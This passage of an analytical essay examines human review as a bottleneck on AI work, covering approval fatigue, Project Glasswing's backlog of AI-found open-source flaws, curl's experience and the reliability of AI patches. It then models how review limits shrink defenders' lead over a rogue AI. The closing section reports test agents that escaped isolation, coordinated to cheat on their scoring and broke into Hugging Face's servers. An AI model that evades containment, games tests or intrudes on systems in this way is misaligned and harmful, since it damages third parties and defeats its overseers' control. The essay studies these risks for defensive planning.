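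Anthropic published these results to promote the automated check, and the testers were working in a practice environment where mistakes had few consequences. Fatigue may not account for all of the drop from 17% to 5%, since people who click through prompts quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Even if it does, it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts already missed 83% of the dangerous commands, and a lighter load would not have changed that.

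People without a software background did somewhat better in an experiment with very few prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which volunteers supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Volunteers who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven, taking about eight seconds per decision. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call lowers the share to 32%, but the actions let through still include reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

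Another group in the experiment first set rules for which kinds of action the assistant had to ask about. They received about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The rules had already blocked some of the actions these volunteers most disliked, so the comparison is imperfect, but fewer prompts did not by themselves lead to more careful decisions.

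According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off approval prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. An engineer who must approve repairs at a power company can't turn on automatic approval, but clicking "approve" on everything has the same result.

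Reviewing may also wear down the skills it requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who mostly watch a machine work gradually lose the ability to judge its work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The paper cites experienced developers who assume that code is correct once it passes its tests, or that an agent will do what its plan describes. It is a position paper that draws heavily on older forms of automation, so it doesn't establish how fast the decline would be. If the argument is right, review capacity could fall over the years even if the number of reviewers stays the same.

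### When more review catches fewer errors

Sending a reviewer more cases can reduce how many dangerous ones they catch if accuracy falls steeply enough with load. As an invented example, suppose AI workers propose 100 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and the company picks at random which ones a reviewer sees. On days with up to 50 cases, the reviewer catches 90% of the dangerous actions they see. Each case beyond 50 makes the reviewer hurry a little more, which lowers the catch rate for the whole day by one percentage point.

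| Cases reviewed | Catch rate | Dangerous actions among them | Caught | Approved by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 70% | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 40% | 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

When reviewers are overloaded, reviewing all 100 cases can catch fewer dangerous actions than reviewing 50 of them at random. If a company could pick out the riskier half first, reviewing fewer would have a larger advantage. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer with an assumed rate of fatigue and found that sending every action to review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions went to review.

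The result depends on how steeply the catch rate declines and which cases get worse reviews. If each extra case lowered the catch rate by half a point instead of one, reviewing all 100 would catch 6.5 dangerous actions, more than reviewing either smaller number would. A reviewer who checks the first 50 carefully and barely glances at the rest catches at least as many as one who stops at 50. The total falls only when extra cases worsen checks that would otherwise have been good, for instance because the reviewer rushes through everything or because the dangerous actions come up late in the day. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers wrote as many comments as before and the only increase was in approvals without comments, so the extra load may have done little harm to their careful reviews.

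The last column of the table matters most for gated actions, because these do not take effect without review. A company that stops at 50 cases a day approves one dangerous action every two days and leaves 50 proposals waiting. If it has the same reviewer handle all 100, it clears the queue but approves six dangerous actions a day. A defender who relies on review to stop dangerous actions should count this reviewer's capacity as 50 cases a day, even though the reviewer can click through 100.

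## AI-found software flaws and the people who must check and fix them

The people who maintain open-source software are already short of review capacity because AI models find flaws in the code much faster than maintainers can check and fix them. Open-source code is public and anyone may propose a change, but the maintainers, many of them volunteers, must approve each one. Companies and governments build their own systems on this code, so a flaw in one small library can expose many machines.

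In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they can find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic also scans open-source code itself and publishes counts that track what happens to the flaws it finds. In its first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the speed of finding flaws used to limit security work, and that the speed of checking, disclosing and patching them now does.

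### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Suppose Mythos Preview flags a network library that an overlong message might crash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls this possible flaw a candidate, meaning a crash or hypothesis that nobody has checked yet. Anthropic passes it to one of six outside security firms. The firm's staff try to reproduce the crash, decide whether the flaw is real, and rate its severity. If the flaw is real, they look for an existing fix and write a private report to the library's maintainers.

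The maintainers then review the report again, since they know how people use the library and the firm may not. They may decide that the crash is an ordinary bug that no attacker could exploit. Otherwise somebody writes a patch, which the maintainers approve and release in a new version. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, which gives users time to update.

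Users then have to install the new version. Many have the library only as part of a larger product, whose developers must update their own copy first. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery that an application may contain many open-source components, and that each one needs its own patch and release, in sequence.

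| Step | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Suspect a flaw | The AI model |
| Reproduce it and rate its severity | A security firm, or maintainers who asked for unchecked reports |
| Report it privately | The firm or Anthropic |
| Decide whether it is a vulnerability | The maintainers |
| Write a patch | The maintainers, an outside contributor or an AI model |
| Approve and release the patch | The maintainers |
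| Install it | Everyone who runs the software |

More computing power speeds up the search and can help with writing patches. Apart from automatic updates, people do most of the rest.

### What happened to Project Glasswing's findings

By May 22, 2026, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, confirming 1,587 (90.6%) as valid and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, some of them unchecked, and knew of patches for 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws were waiting for disclosure. Several maintainers told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

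Newer figures cover flaws of every severity. The May numbers in the table come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted in Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and in eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The November numbers come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) calls human review "the rate limiting step". The last column shows the average daily increase over the 164 days between the two dates.

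| | May 22 | November 2 | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

For every patch that maintainers released in those months, Anthropic's models flagged 28 more suspected flaws and maintainers received between six and seven more reports. The number of reports without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. The security firms had looked at only 17% of the suspected flaws.

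Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has audited these numbers using Anthropic's ledger, a public list with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. The fingerprints let anyone later confirm that Anthropic did not alter the findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings in September, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger marked 202 as fixed, while the dashboard gave 421. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in the ledger, 15 more than in September, and called the result a "staggering failure".

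The dashboard's count rose by 208 over roughly the same period. The German writer Patrick Cornelißen compares the two sets of figures in *Glasswing* (2026). He explains that the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck used the narrower "fixed" label. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen notes, which may explain its sharp tone but doesn't make its numbers wrong. Even by Anthropic's broader count, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

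### Why most reported flaws have no patch yet

A low patch count doesn't prove that reviewers are the constraint. In May, Anthropic said most reports were still early in their 90-day window and it expected many more patches soon. That explanation was weaker by November, when every report sent before May 22 was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 early reports, about 60% would still be unpatched. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic has since dropped some reports as duplicates. Many of the other reports are recent, so the 12% will probably rise.

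Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high or critical flaw found by Mythos Preview. This average presumably covers only patched flaws, because if two weeks were typical of all reports, maintainers would have patched far more than 629 of them by November.

Some patches are missing from the count. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for the fix itself. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products, according to Cornelißen. VulnCheck found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the CVE catalog, the main public list of known flaws. That is about twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger.

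Maintainers may also leave a flaw alone because it hardly matters, but reading a valid report still takes their time. Garrity found that, among flaws for which the ledger gave both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's reported accuracy of 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that the firms reviewed, and it counts flaws that maintainers won't fix as well as flaws that somebody had already reported.

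Companies that maintain their own code patch flaws much faster. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. In three weeks it helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day, which is some 30 times the later rate for Anthropic's open-source reports. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to customers being able to change their own code without going through disclosure or waiting for a volunteer. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how many customers took part, how serious the flaws were, or how carefully people read the patches.

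Firefox is open source, but its maker, Mozilla, pays developers to maintain it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single version of the browser. Publishing the code evidently didn't prevent this, and having paid staff with authority over the code probably helped a great deal.

Ownership and pay partly overlap with review capacity, since they determine how many people may approve a change and how many hours they can give it. If volunteers can review only in the evenings, paying them for two days a week could add more capacity than a tool that makes each review slightly quicker.

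Maintainers seem to be a tighter limit than the security firms. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through the reviewed route. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws with an existing fix. Anthropic says that many others are real but still unreported for lack of capacity, and that it chooses which maintainers to contact partly by how many reports they already have. Hiring a seventh firm would therefore increase the number of confirmed flaws more than the number of patches.

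### curl and its six reviewers

The best account of what it is like to receive security reports comes from curl, a program and library for moving data over the internet, with many billions of installations. According to *The 2026 curl team*, by lead developer Stenberg (2026), six people assess the reports and make decisions for the project, and the role is unpaid.

In early 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, to discourage people from sending careless AI-written reports (ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*). Many of those reports described functions that did not exist or crashes that had never happened. Stenberg wrote in October that such fabrications had practically disappeared since the spring and that the problem was now "high volume, high quality". Better reports take longer to deal with. In slides from the same month, *High volume AI vulnerability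 reports*, Stenberg (2026) estimated that each one takes hours to days to assess and understand, after which the fix is usually quick.

Stenberg (2026) wrote in the October 24 issue of the email newsletter *Daniel's week* that curl received about ten new reports a day for several days in late October. If each took three hours, which is near the low end of Stenberg's range, the reports would require 30 hours of work a day, or five hours from each of the six people who handle them. Some of these people have other jobs, and all of them also develop curl.

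To cope with its workload, the curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for part of the summer and postponed a release by two weeks. Since October 26 it has also handled flaws of low or medium severity in public, which made up more than 90% of recent submissions. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the team made this change because its main maintainers felt "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink". Each report still takes as much effort, but outsiders can share the work. Working in public also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before the fix ships, a risk the team accepted only for flaws that would do limited damage.

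A few days after the change, curl joined OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that sends AI findings to projects without human review. On November 5, curl received an automated email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which the maintainers worked through over the following days. Stenberg (2026) reports the verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
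| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The finding that was completely wrong had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. In 41 of the 45 cases (91%), the scanner had found something that needed fixing, but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities. That helps a project that wants fewer bugs, but a defender racing an attacker would have spent most of those days on problems that no attacker could use. The vulnerability rate is low partly because the team has raised its standard for what counts as one.

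Some findings came with a patch that was almost exactly right. More often, a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on November 18. In early December the scanner sent 25 more findings, all rated low, and the team put them off until after its next release, according to Stenberg's newsletter of December 5 (2026). The team already had enough work for that release, with 19 vulnerabilities to document and 43 patches to copy into older versions that curl still supports.

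Stenberg has considered leaving the scanner program if the findings stay this trivial, but he rejects the advice to ignore all AI reports. Anthropic's scanner has also found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which under rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on the victim's machine. A maintainer can't tell whether a report describes another serious flaw without reading it.

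The public process has attracted helpers. Stenberg (2026) wrote in the newsletter of November 21 that more than 200 people had contributed code to curl that year, a record, and that five of the newcomers had each made at least ten changes. Many contributors use AI to write their code, and Stenberg now spends more time reviewing other people's work. In October the team cut the limit on open proposed changes to two per contributor, partly because some people didn't seem to understand what their AI agent had written. Newcomers currently add to the queue as well as helping to shorten it, though the best of them may become reviewers over time.

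Other projects report the same strain. Catanzaro (2026), a developer of the Linux desktop system GNOME, writes in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* that most AI reports are now pretty good. Large numbers of good reports can still overwhelm volunteers, Catanzaro adds, and reviewing a submitted fix is more unwelcome work for them. According to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, the CVE catalog grew by 88,601 entries between January and October 29, 2026, 125% more than in the same period of 2025. A large share of those entries concern open-source projects.

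The number of reviewers can also fall. The current maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library that encrypts internet connections, will stop work on it in April 2027, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 16, 2026. Their reasons may be unrelated to AI reports. Stenberg doubts that a new team will appear in time and says that curl may have to drop support for the library.

### Filtering reports before maintainers see them

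Producing a list of suspected flaws now costs far less than checking it. In an example Stenberg quotes from Contrast Security, which sells security tools, an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to check them, which would cost about $128,000. The half hour is the company's assumption, and curl's experience suggests that it is too short for a serious report.

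Somebody therefore has to throw out most findings before they reach the maintainers. GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects, tried this with Microsoft, using a scanner that Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) describes as a tool for its Windows security team. The pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects, according to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026). The projects received an average of 16 or 17 reports each, instead of several hundred findings.

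Such filtering saves human time if software removes the duplicates and false alarms. If engineers at a large company do it, the work moves to people with more time to spare, which still helps when the maintainers are the scarcest reviewers. In both cases, the same people must still approve the 99 fixes.

Engineers at the security company Aisle ran AI tools on curl's code for about a year, checked the results, and wrote several dozen of the changes themselves. This led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group has found in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, reports "nothing but positive experiences" and credits the skilled team behind the findings. So the maintainers' complaint is about unfinished work, and they can welcome a large number of AI findings if somebody else has done most of the labor.

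Cornelißen makes a similar case for his own small project, which reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects after checking each one. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the findings. The average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports per project alone doesn't explain why the shares of fixed flaws are so different. Careful checking may explain part of the difference, and so may the choice of projects and the age of the reports.

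By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws, and the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" them. Projects that enroll in its scanner service get their reports sooner and do the checking themselves. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the burden to maintainers. Enrollment is voluntary, though, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

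Sending maintainers unchecked reports has already wasted some effort. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In November, the dashboard showed 3,225, because Anthropic had found that many reports duplicated its other findings and had also withdrawn some. Maintainers had apparently received many flaws more than once, and software could probably have caught many of the duplicates before anyone read them.

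Asking finders to do more of the work also has limits. Some GNOME maintainers want people to understand an AI report and rewrite it in their own words before sending it. Catanzaro replies that rewriting 100 reports would take months, and that outsiders who report flaws as a favor would more likely give up or publish them elsewhere. Flaws published elsewhere would be public before any maintainer had seen them.

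### How often AI-written patches work

If AI models wrote reliable patches, maintainers could approve them quickly and the backlog would shrink. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarizes a disagreement between two security companies about how close the models are to writing such patches.

Researchers at the password manager company 1Password tested models on six severe flaws that required nontrivial changes in several parts of a program to fix. The study's co-author Keith Hoodlet said in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that all six were less than two months old, so that the models could not simply recall the official fix from their training data. In 26% of attempts, the models fully repaired the flaw without materially changing the program's behavior. In 53.9%, they left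 the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. In the remaining 20% or so, they presumably closed the flaw but changed how the program behaved.

The security firm Trail of Bits re-examined the experiment and called it misleading. Some prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or had forbidden them to run tests, and the researchers had used only the default reasoning setting. After excluding cases in which a model seemed to have used the official fix, the firm found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the attack supplied with the flaw.

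The two figures measure different things. A patch can block one attack while leaving another route to the same flaw, and Trail of Bits itself warned that 86% is far too generous as a measure of full repair. But bad prompts probably lowered the 26% figure, and the flaws were harder than most. The best estimate for a wider range of flaws comes from PatchBench, a test that uses C and C++ programs. Its developers took steps against memorized fixes and checked that each patch fixed the flaw itself, not just one example of it, without breaking the program. The AI systems succeeded about half the time. The best one solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any system.

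Running the known attack against each patch removes only the obvious failures. Suppose that, of 100 AI patches, 86 block the attack and 50 are correct. If a maintainer reviews only the 86, 36 of them, or 42%, would still be wrong. That percentage is only illustrative, because the 86% and 50% rates come from different sets of flaws, but passing the test isn't enough reason to approve a patch.

### Why a patch can take as long to check as to write

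A maintainer has to understand a flaw before repairing it, and needs nearly the same understanding to judge someone else's repair. In the severe curl flaw that Anthropic found, for example, a server could cut off an upload in a way that made curl release the memory describing the transfer but keep a pointer to it. The server could then fill that memory with its own data, which curl would treat as part of the program.

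An AI model could write a patch, perhaps three lines long, that stops the known attack by clearing the pointer in the sequence of events the attack uses. But to judge the patch, a reviewer would still have to know every other way a transfer can end and every other place curl keeps such a pointer. A developer who knew all that could write the patch in minutes. The 1Password researchers concluded that, for complex flaws, a reviewer who understands enough to judge a patch confidently could often have written a good one.

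A small calculation shows how little a ready-made patch may save. Let *u* be the time needed to understand the flaw, *k* the time to write a patch after that, *c* the time to read the AI's patch, and *p* the chance that the patch is correct. If the maintainer rewrites every bad patch, the times are:

by hand = *u* + *k*

with an AI patch = *u* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *k*

The time saved by the AI patch is *p* × *k* − *c*. This leaves out the time spent understanding the flaw, because the maintainer has to understand it with or without the patch. Suppose understanding the flaw takes three hours, writing a patch takes 30 minutes, and reading the AI's patch takes ten minutes. These figures are invented, but they fit Stenberg's remark that the fix is usually quick.

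| Chance that the AI patch is correct | Maintainer's time per flaw | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI patch | 210 minutes | |
| 26% | 212 minutes | None, 2 minutes lost |
| 59% | 202 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100% | 190 minutes | 20 minutes |

Even patches that were always correct would save less than a tenth of the maintainer's time if the maintainer still had to verify them. This calculation is too pessimistic for simple flaws. Many repairs affect only one line or a few adjacent ones, and Wheeler notes that AI can be especially good at those. The maintainer may then understand the problem quickly, and most of the work is typing, testing and paperwork that AI can take over.

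For harder flaws, AI would have to reduce the time needed to understand the problem. It already does some of this, since reports now often include a small program that triggers the flaw, which used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job, according to Stenberg. Machine-checked proofs could sometimes replace part of the reading. Long, repetitive AI reports reduce these savings, and Stenberg finds human reports easier to use in that respect.

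A maintainer can also save time by approving a patch without fully understanding it, but others are likely to find what the maintainer missed. As soon as curl publishes fixes, researchers run AI models over them to look for gaps and similar mistakes nearby, and attackers can do the same.

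## How the review limit changes the balance with a rogue AI

If defenders' AI workers find flaws faster than people can approve the repairs, the defenders can use fewer AI workers than their chips could run. How many fewer depends on how many reviewers they have, how many AI workers each reviewer can support, how much of the work needs approval, and whether work that needs no approval can do the same job. The rogue AI does not have this limit, but it has disadvantages of its own.

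### How many AI workers the defenders can use

Take defenders who need gated and ungated work in fixed proportions, so that more of one is useless without more of the other. With a gated share of 50%, each AI worker on gated work needs one on ungated work alongside it. The number of reviewers times their span gives the number of AI workers who can do gated work. Dividing that by the gated share gives the size of the whole workforce, unless the defenders run out of chips first:

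usable AI workers = the smaller of *N* and (reviewers × span / gated share)

Here *N* is the number of AI workers the defenders' chips could run. The effective compute lead is the number of usable workers divided by the number the rogue AI runs.

As an example with invented inputs, suppose defenders have chips for 1,000,000 AI workers and 10,000 reviewers on duty. Each reviewer has a span of 6.4, as in the earlier example where every AI worker needed a 15-minute decision every two hours. The rogue AI runs 10,000 workers, and none of them needs approval. The defenders' raw lead is 100 to 1, but their reviewers can support only 64,000 workers on gated work.

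| Gated share | Workforce the reviewers could support | Workers the defenders can use | Effective lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,400,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 to 1 |
| 10% | 640,000 | 640,000 | 64 to 1 |
| 50% | 128,000 | 128,000 | 12.8 to 1 |
| 100% | 64,000 | 64,000 | 6.4 to 1 |

Reviewers can keep up with 64,000 of the million AI workers on gated tasks, so the limit starts to bind at a gated share of 6.4%. Below that share, reviewers have time to spare and the defenders can use every chip. At 50%, the defenders can use 64,000 workers on gated tasks and 64,000 on ungated ones, and they have no useful work for the other 872,000.

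A lead of 12.8 to 1 is still large, but the example rests on assumptions that favor the defenders. Keeping 10,000 reviewers on duty at all hours takes about 42,000 people working 40-hour weeks. If the defenders employ only 10,000, the lead falls to about 3 to 1 at a gated share of 50%, and to 1.5 to 1 at 100%. The formula also treats the reviewers as one pool, although most can approve actions only at their own organization. If half of them work at organizations with nothing to approve, the usable AI workforce falls by a further half.

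### What more chips do for each side

Once the review limit binds, *N* drops out of the formula, so the defenders gain nothing from more chips. The rogue AI still gets the full benefit of any chips it adds, because every new worker can act without human review. The table starts from a gated share of 50%.

| Change | Raw lead | Effective lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 to 1 | 12.8 to 1 |
| Defenders double their computing power | 200 to 1 | 12.8 to 1 |
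| Defenders double their reviewers | 100 to 1 | 25.6 to 1 |
| The rogue AI doubles its computing power | 50 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |
| Both sides double their computing power | 100 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |

In the last row, the defenders still have 99% of the world's chips but lose half their effective lead. When the review limit is binding, their position depends on the absolute size of the rogue AI rather than on the share of chips that the hopeful argument relies on.

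General growth in computing power therefore works against the defenders. If both sides' computing power kept growing at the recent rate of 4.6-fold a year while the number of reviewers and their span stayed the same, the defenders' raw lead would remain 100-fold, but their effective lead would fall from 12.8-fold to 2.8-fold within a year. After about 20 months, the two sides would have equal numbers of usable workers.

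A small gated share only delays the problem. At 1%, the limit doesn't bind today, but it would once the defenders had chips for 6.4 million workers, about 15 months later at the same growth rate. From then on, their lead would shrink just as fast.

This projection assumes that the rogue AI can expand as quickly as the whole industry, which is doubtful for an AI that has to steal or secretly rent its computers.

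### When ungated work can replace gated work

The assumption of fixed proportions may be too strict. Defenders who can't get permission to clean strangers' infected machines can still protect their own machines from the infected ones. If a worker on ungated tasks achieved as much as one on gated tasks, the defenders would put 64,000 workers on gated work and the other 936,000 on ungated work, and their lead would stay at 100 to 1 however few reviewers they had.

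More often, the substitute will be less effective. For example, blocking traffic from an infected server protects one company, while cleaning the server protects everyone it could attack. The table shows the lead when each ungated worker achieves only a fraction of what a gated worker does.

| Value of an ungated worker, relative to a gated one | Effective lead |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 to 1 |
| 50% | 53 to 1 |
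| 10% | 16 to 1 |
| 0% | 6.4 to 1 |

Ungated tasks help even if they are poor substitutes for gated ones, because the defenders have so many spare workers. If a worker on an ungated task achieves only 10% as much as a worker on a gated one, the 936,000 workers on ungated tasks still achieve more in total than the 64,000 on gated tasks. But this calculation assumes the spare workers never run out of useful things to do. After AI workers have searched a company's code a hundred times, another search will probably find little.

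### A model between the two extremes

Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which human judgment and AI labor can partly replace each other. They multiply the two together using what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

effective labor = *H*^(1 − *α*) × *V*^*α*

*H* is people's capacity to steer and check work, which equals their expertise times the hours they spend doing so. *V* is the labor on tasks whose success a metric can capture, such as writing code that has to pass a test. It includes the hours people spend on such tasks, plus AI labor multiplied by *s*, the share of AI labor that people can verify, so the rest of the AI labor adds nothing. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and the higher it is, the more output depends on *V* rather than *H*.

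In this model, adding AI workers always helps, but by less and less. If *α* is 0.5 and human capacity stays fixed, doubling the verified AI labor raises output by 41%, and multiplying it by ten raises output 3.2-fold. Each hour of human judgment becomes more valuable as AI labor increases.

A task belongs to the verifiable share only if it passes two cost tests. AI must do it more cheaply than a person would, and a person must be able to verify the result for less than the defender is willing to pay. The cost of verifying is:

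cost to verify = wage × time until the truth comes out / expertise

Catalini, Hui and Wu base the cost of verification on the time until a result is known to be right or wrong, not just the time spent checking it, because whoever approved the result is answerable for it until then. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer costs $100 an hour and has an expertise of 1, and that the defender will pay up to $1,000 to verify a patch. If an error in the patch would crash the servers within an hour, verification costs $100. If an error would stay hidden for a month, verification costs $72,000, which is far over the defender's limit. The defender can only pay to verify patches whose errors would show within ten hours.

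Better engineers don't necessarily help. Tripling their expertise extends the affordable delay to 30 hours if their wage stays the same, but it falls to seven and a half hours if they cost $400 an hour. The paper calls this a potential "verification cost disease".

The verifiable share can't exceed the share of tasks that people have the capacity to check, however much computing power grows. That ceiling may drop, because in the model people gain expertise only by doing or practicing the work. If AI did all the work and nobody practiced, expertise that faded by 10% a year would halve in about seven years. That decline is too slow to matter in a contest that lasts weeks, but it could reduce the number of good reviewers before such a contest begins.

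The paper doesn't model a contest with a rogue AI, but one can fit its formula to the example. Assume a gated share of 50%, and assume that the defenders lose nothing at 128,000 workers, the point where the reviewers can just keep up. Beyond that point, let output grow as the number of workers raised to the power *α*. The effective lead is then:

effective lead = (lead with fixed proportions)^(1 − *α*) × (raw lead)^*α*

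With fixed proportions the lead was 12.8, and the raw lead is 100.

| *α* | Effective lead |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 12.8 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 21 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 36 to 1 |
| 0.75 | 60 to 1 |
| 1 (review never limits output) | 100 to 1 |

These leads assume that people can verify all of the AI labor. If they could verify only half, the lead at *α* = 0.5 would be 25 to 1.

The defenders now gain something from extra chips, though less than the rogue AI does. At *α* = 0.5, doubling the defenders' computing power multiplies their lead by 1.41, while doubling the rogue AI's still halves it. If both sides double, the lead shrinks by 29%. If both sides' computing power grew 4.6-fold a year, the lead would fall from 36 to 17 in the first year and to 8 in the second, and the two sides would become equal after nearly five years instead of 20 months.

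The Cobb-Douglas function that Catalini, Hui and Wu use does not cap output. As long as people can verify some of the AI labor, enough additional AI labor can raise output to any level. The function therefore supports a weaker conclusion than their statement that the economic value of AI "remains strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth". A strict cap requires something closer to the fixed proportions above. They chose the function because it is simple to work with, and they note that other forms would make it easier or harder to substitute one input for another.

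Their verifiable share also doesn't depend on how many AI workers are running. If an engineer has time to verify one patch of a certain kind, the formula counts a million such patches as verifiable too, even though they would wait in a queue for years. The shortage of reviewers' hours enters the model only through *H*.

There is little evidence about the right value of *α*, which probably differs between tasks. Project Glasswing suggests a low value for patching other people's software, since suspected flaws piled up much faster than patches. The value is probably higher for a company that maintains its own code, because it can move people and AI workers between tasks. The value also depends on how much time defenders have. During a weekend-long attack, they have to work with existing procedures, but over a year they can redesign their work so that less of it needs approval.

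### Running the surplus without review

Defenders with 872,000 idle workers will be tempted to let them act without approval. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* includes a formula for what that might cost. It treats part of the unverified labor as a leak, meaning work that consumes resources and may satisfy the metrics but goes against what people wanted:

leak = (1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × AI labor deployed

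The alignment of the AI workers, *τ*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means they do exactly what people intend. Suppose the defenders deploy all one million workers and can verify 90% of the work. The leak equals the labor of 1,000 workers if *τ* is 0.99 and 10,000 workers if *τ* is 0.9, and 10,000 is as many as the rogue AI has.

Most of that leaked labor would be useless rather than hostile, such as patches that pass their tests without fixing the flaw. But defenders fighting a rogue AI also have reason to fear hostile work, because their own models may resemble the rogue AI. Defenders who can tolerate only a certain leak can solve the formula for the number of workers they can deploy. If they can tolerate a leak of 100 workers' worth of labor and *τ* is 0.99, they can deploy up to 100,000 workers, which gives them a lead of 10 to 1. Their lead was 12.8 to 1 when reviewers approved all the gated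 work, so skipping review helps only if defenders trust their AI workers a great deal or can tolerate a larger leak.

### What a rogue AI still has to pay for

A rogue AI doesn't have to wait for a supervisor, but it has to obtain computers, hide its activity, correct its copies' mistakes and keep those copies from interfering with each other. The best public evidence on these burdens comes from a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

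The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service for downloading software, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

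These agents were only partly a rogue AI. They acted outside OpenAI's control, but they ran on OpenAI's chips and pursued little beyond passing a test. The incident is therefore better evidence of the harm mistakes do and the difficulty of coordination than of how hard it is to obtain computers or stay hidden.

It also shows how quickly agents can act when they don't have to wait for approval. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. According to OpenAI, they went from running code in a single server process to having administrator-level access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. A repair needing 20 approvals, as in the earlier example, would have spent ten of those hours waiting for them.

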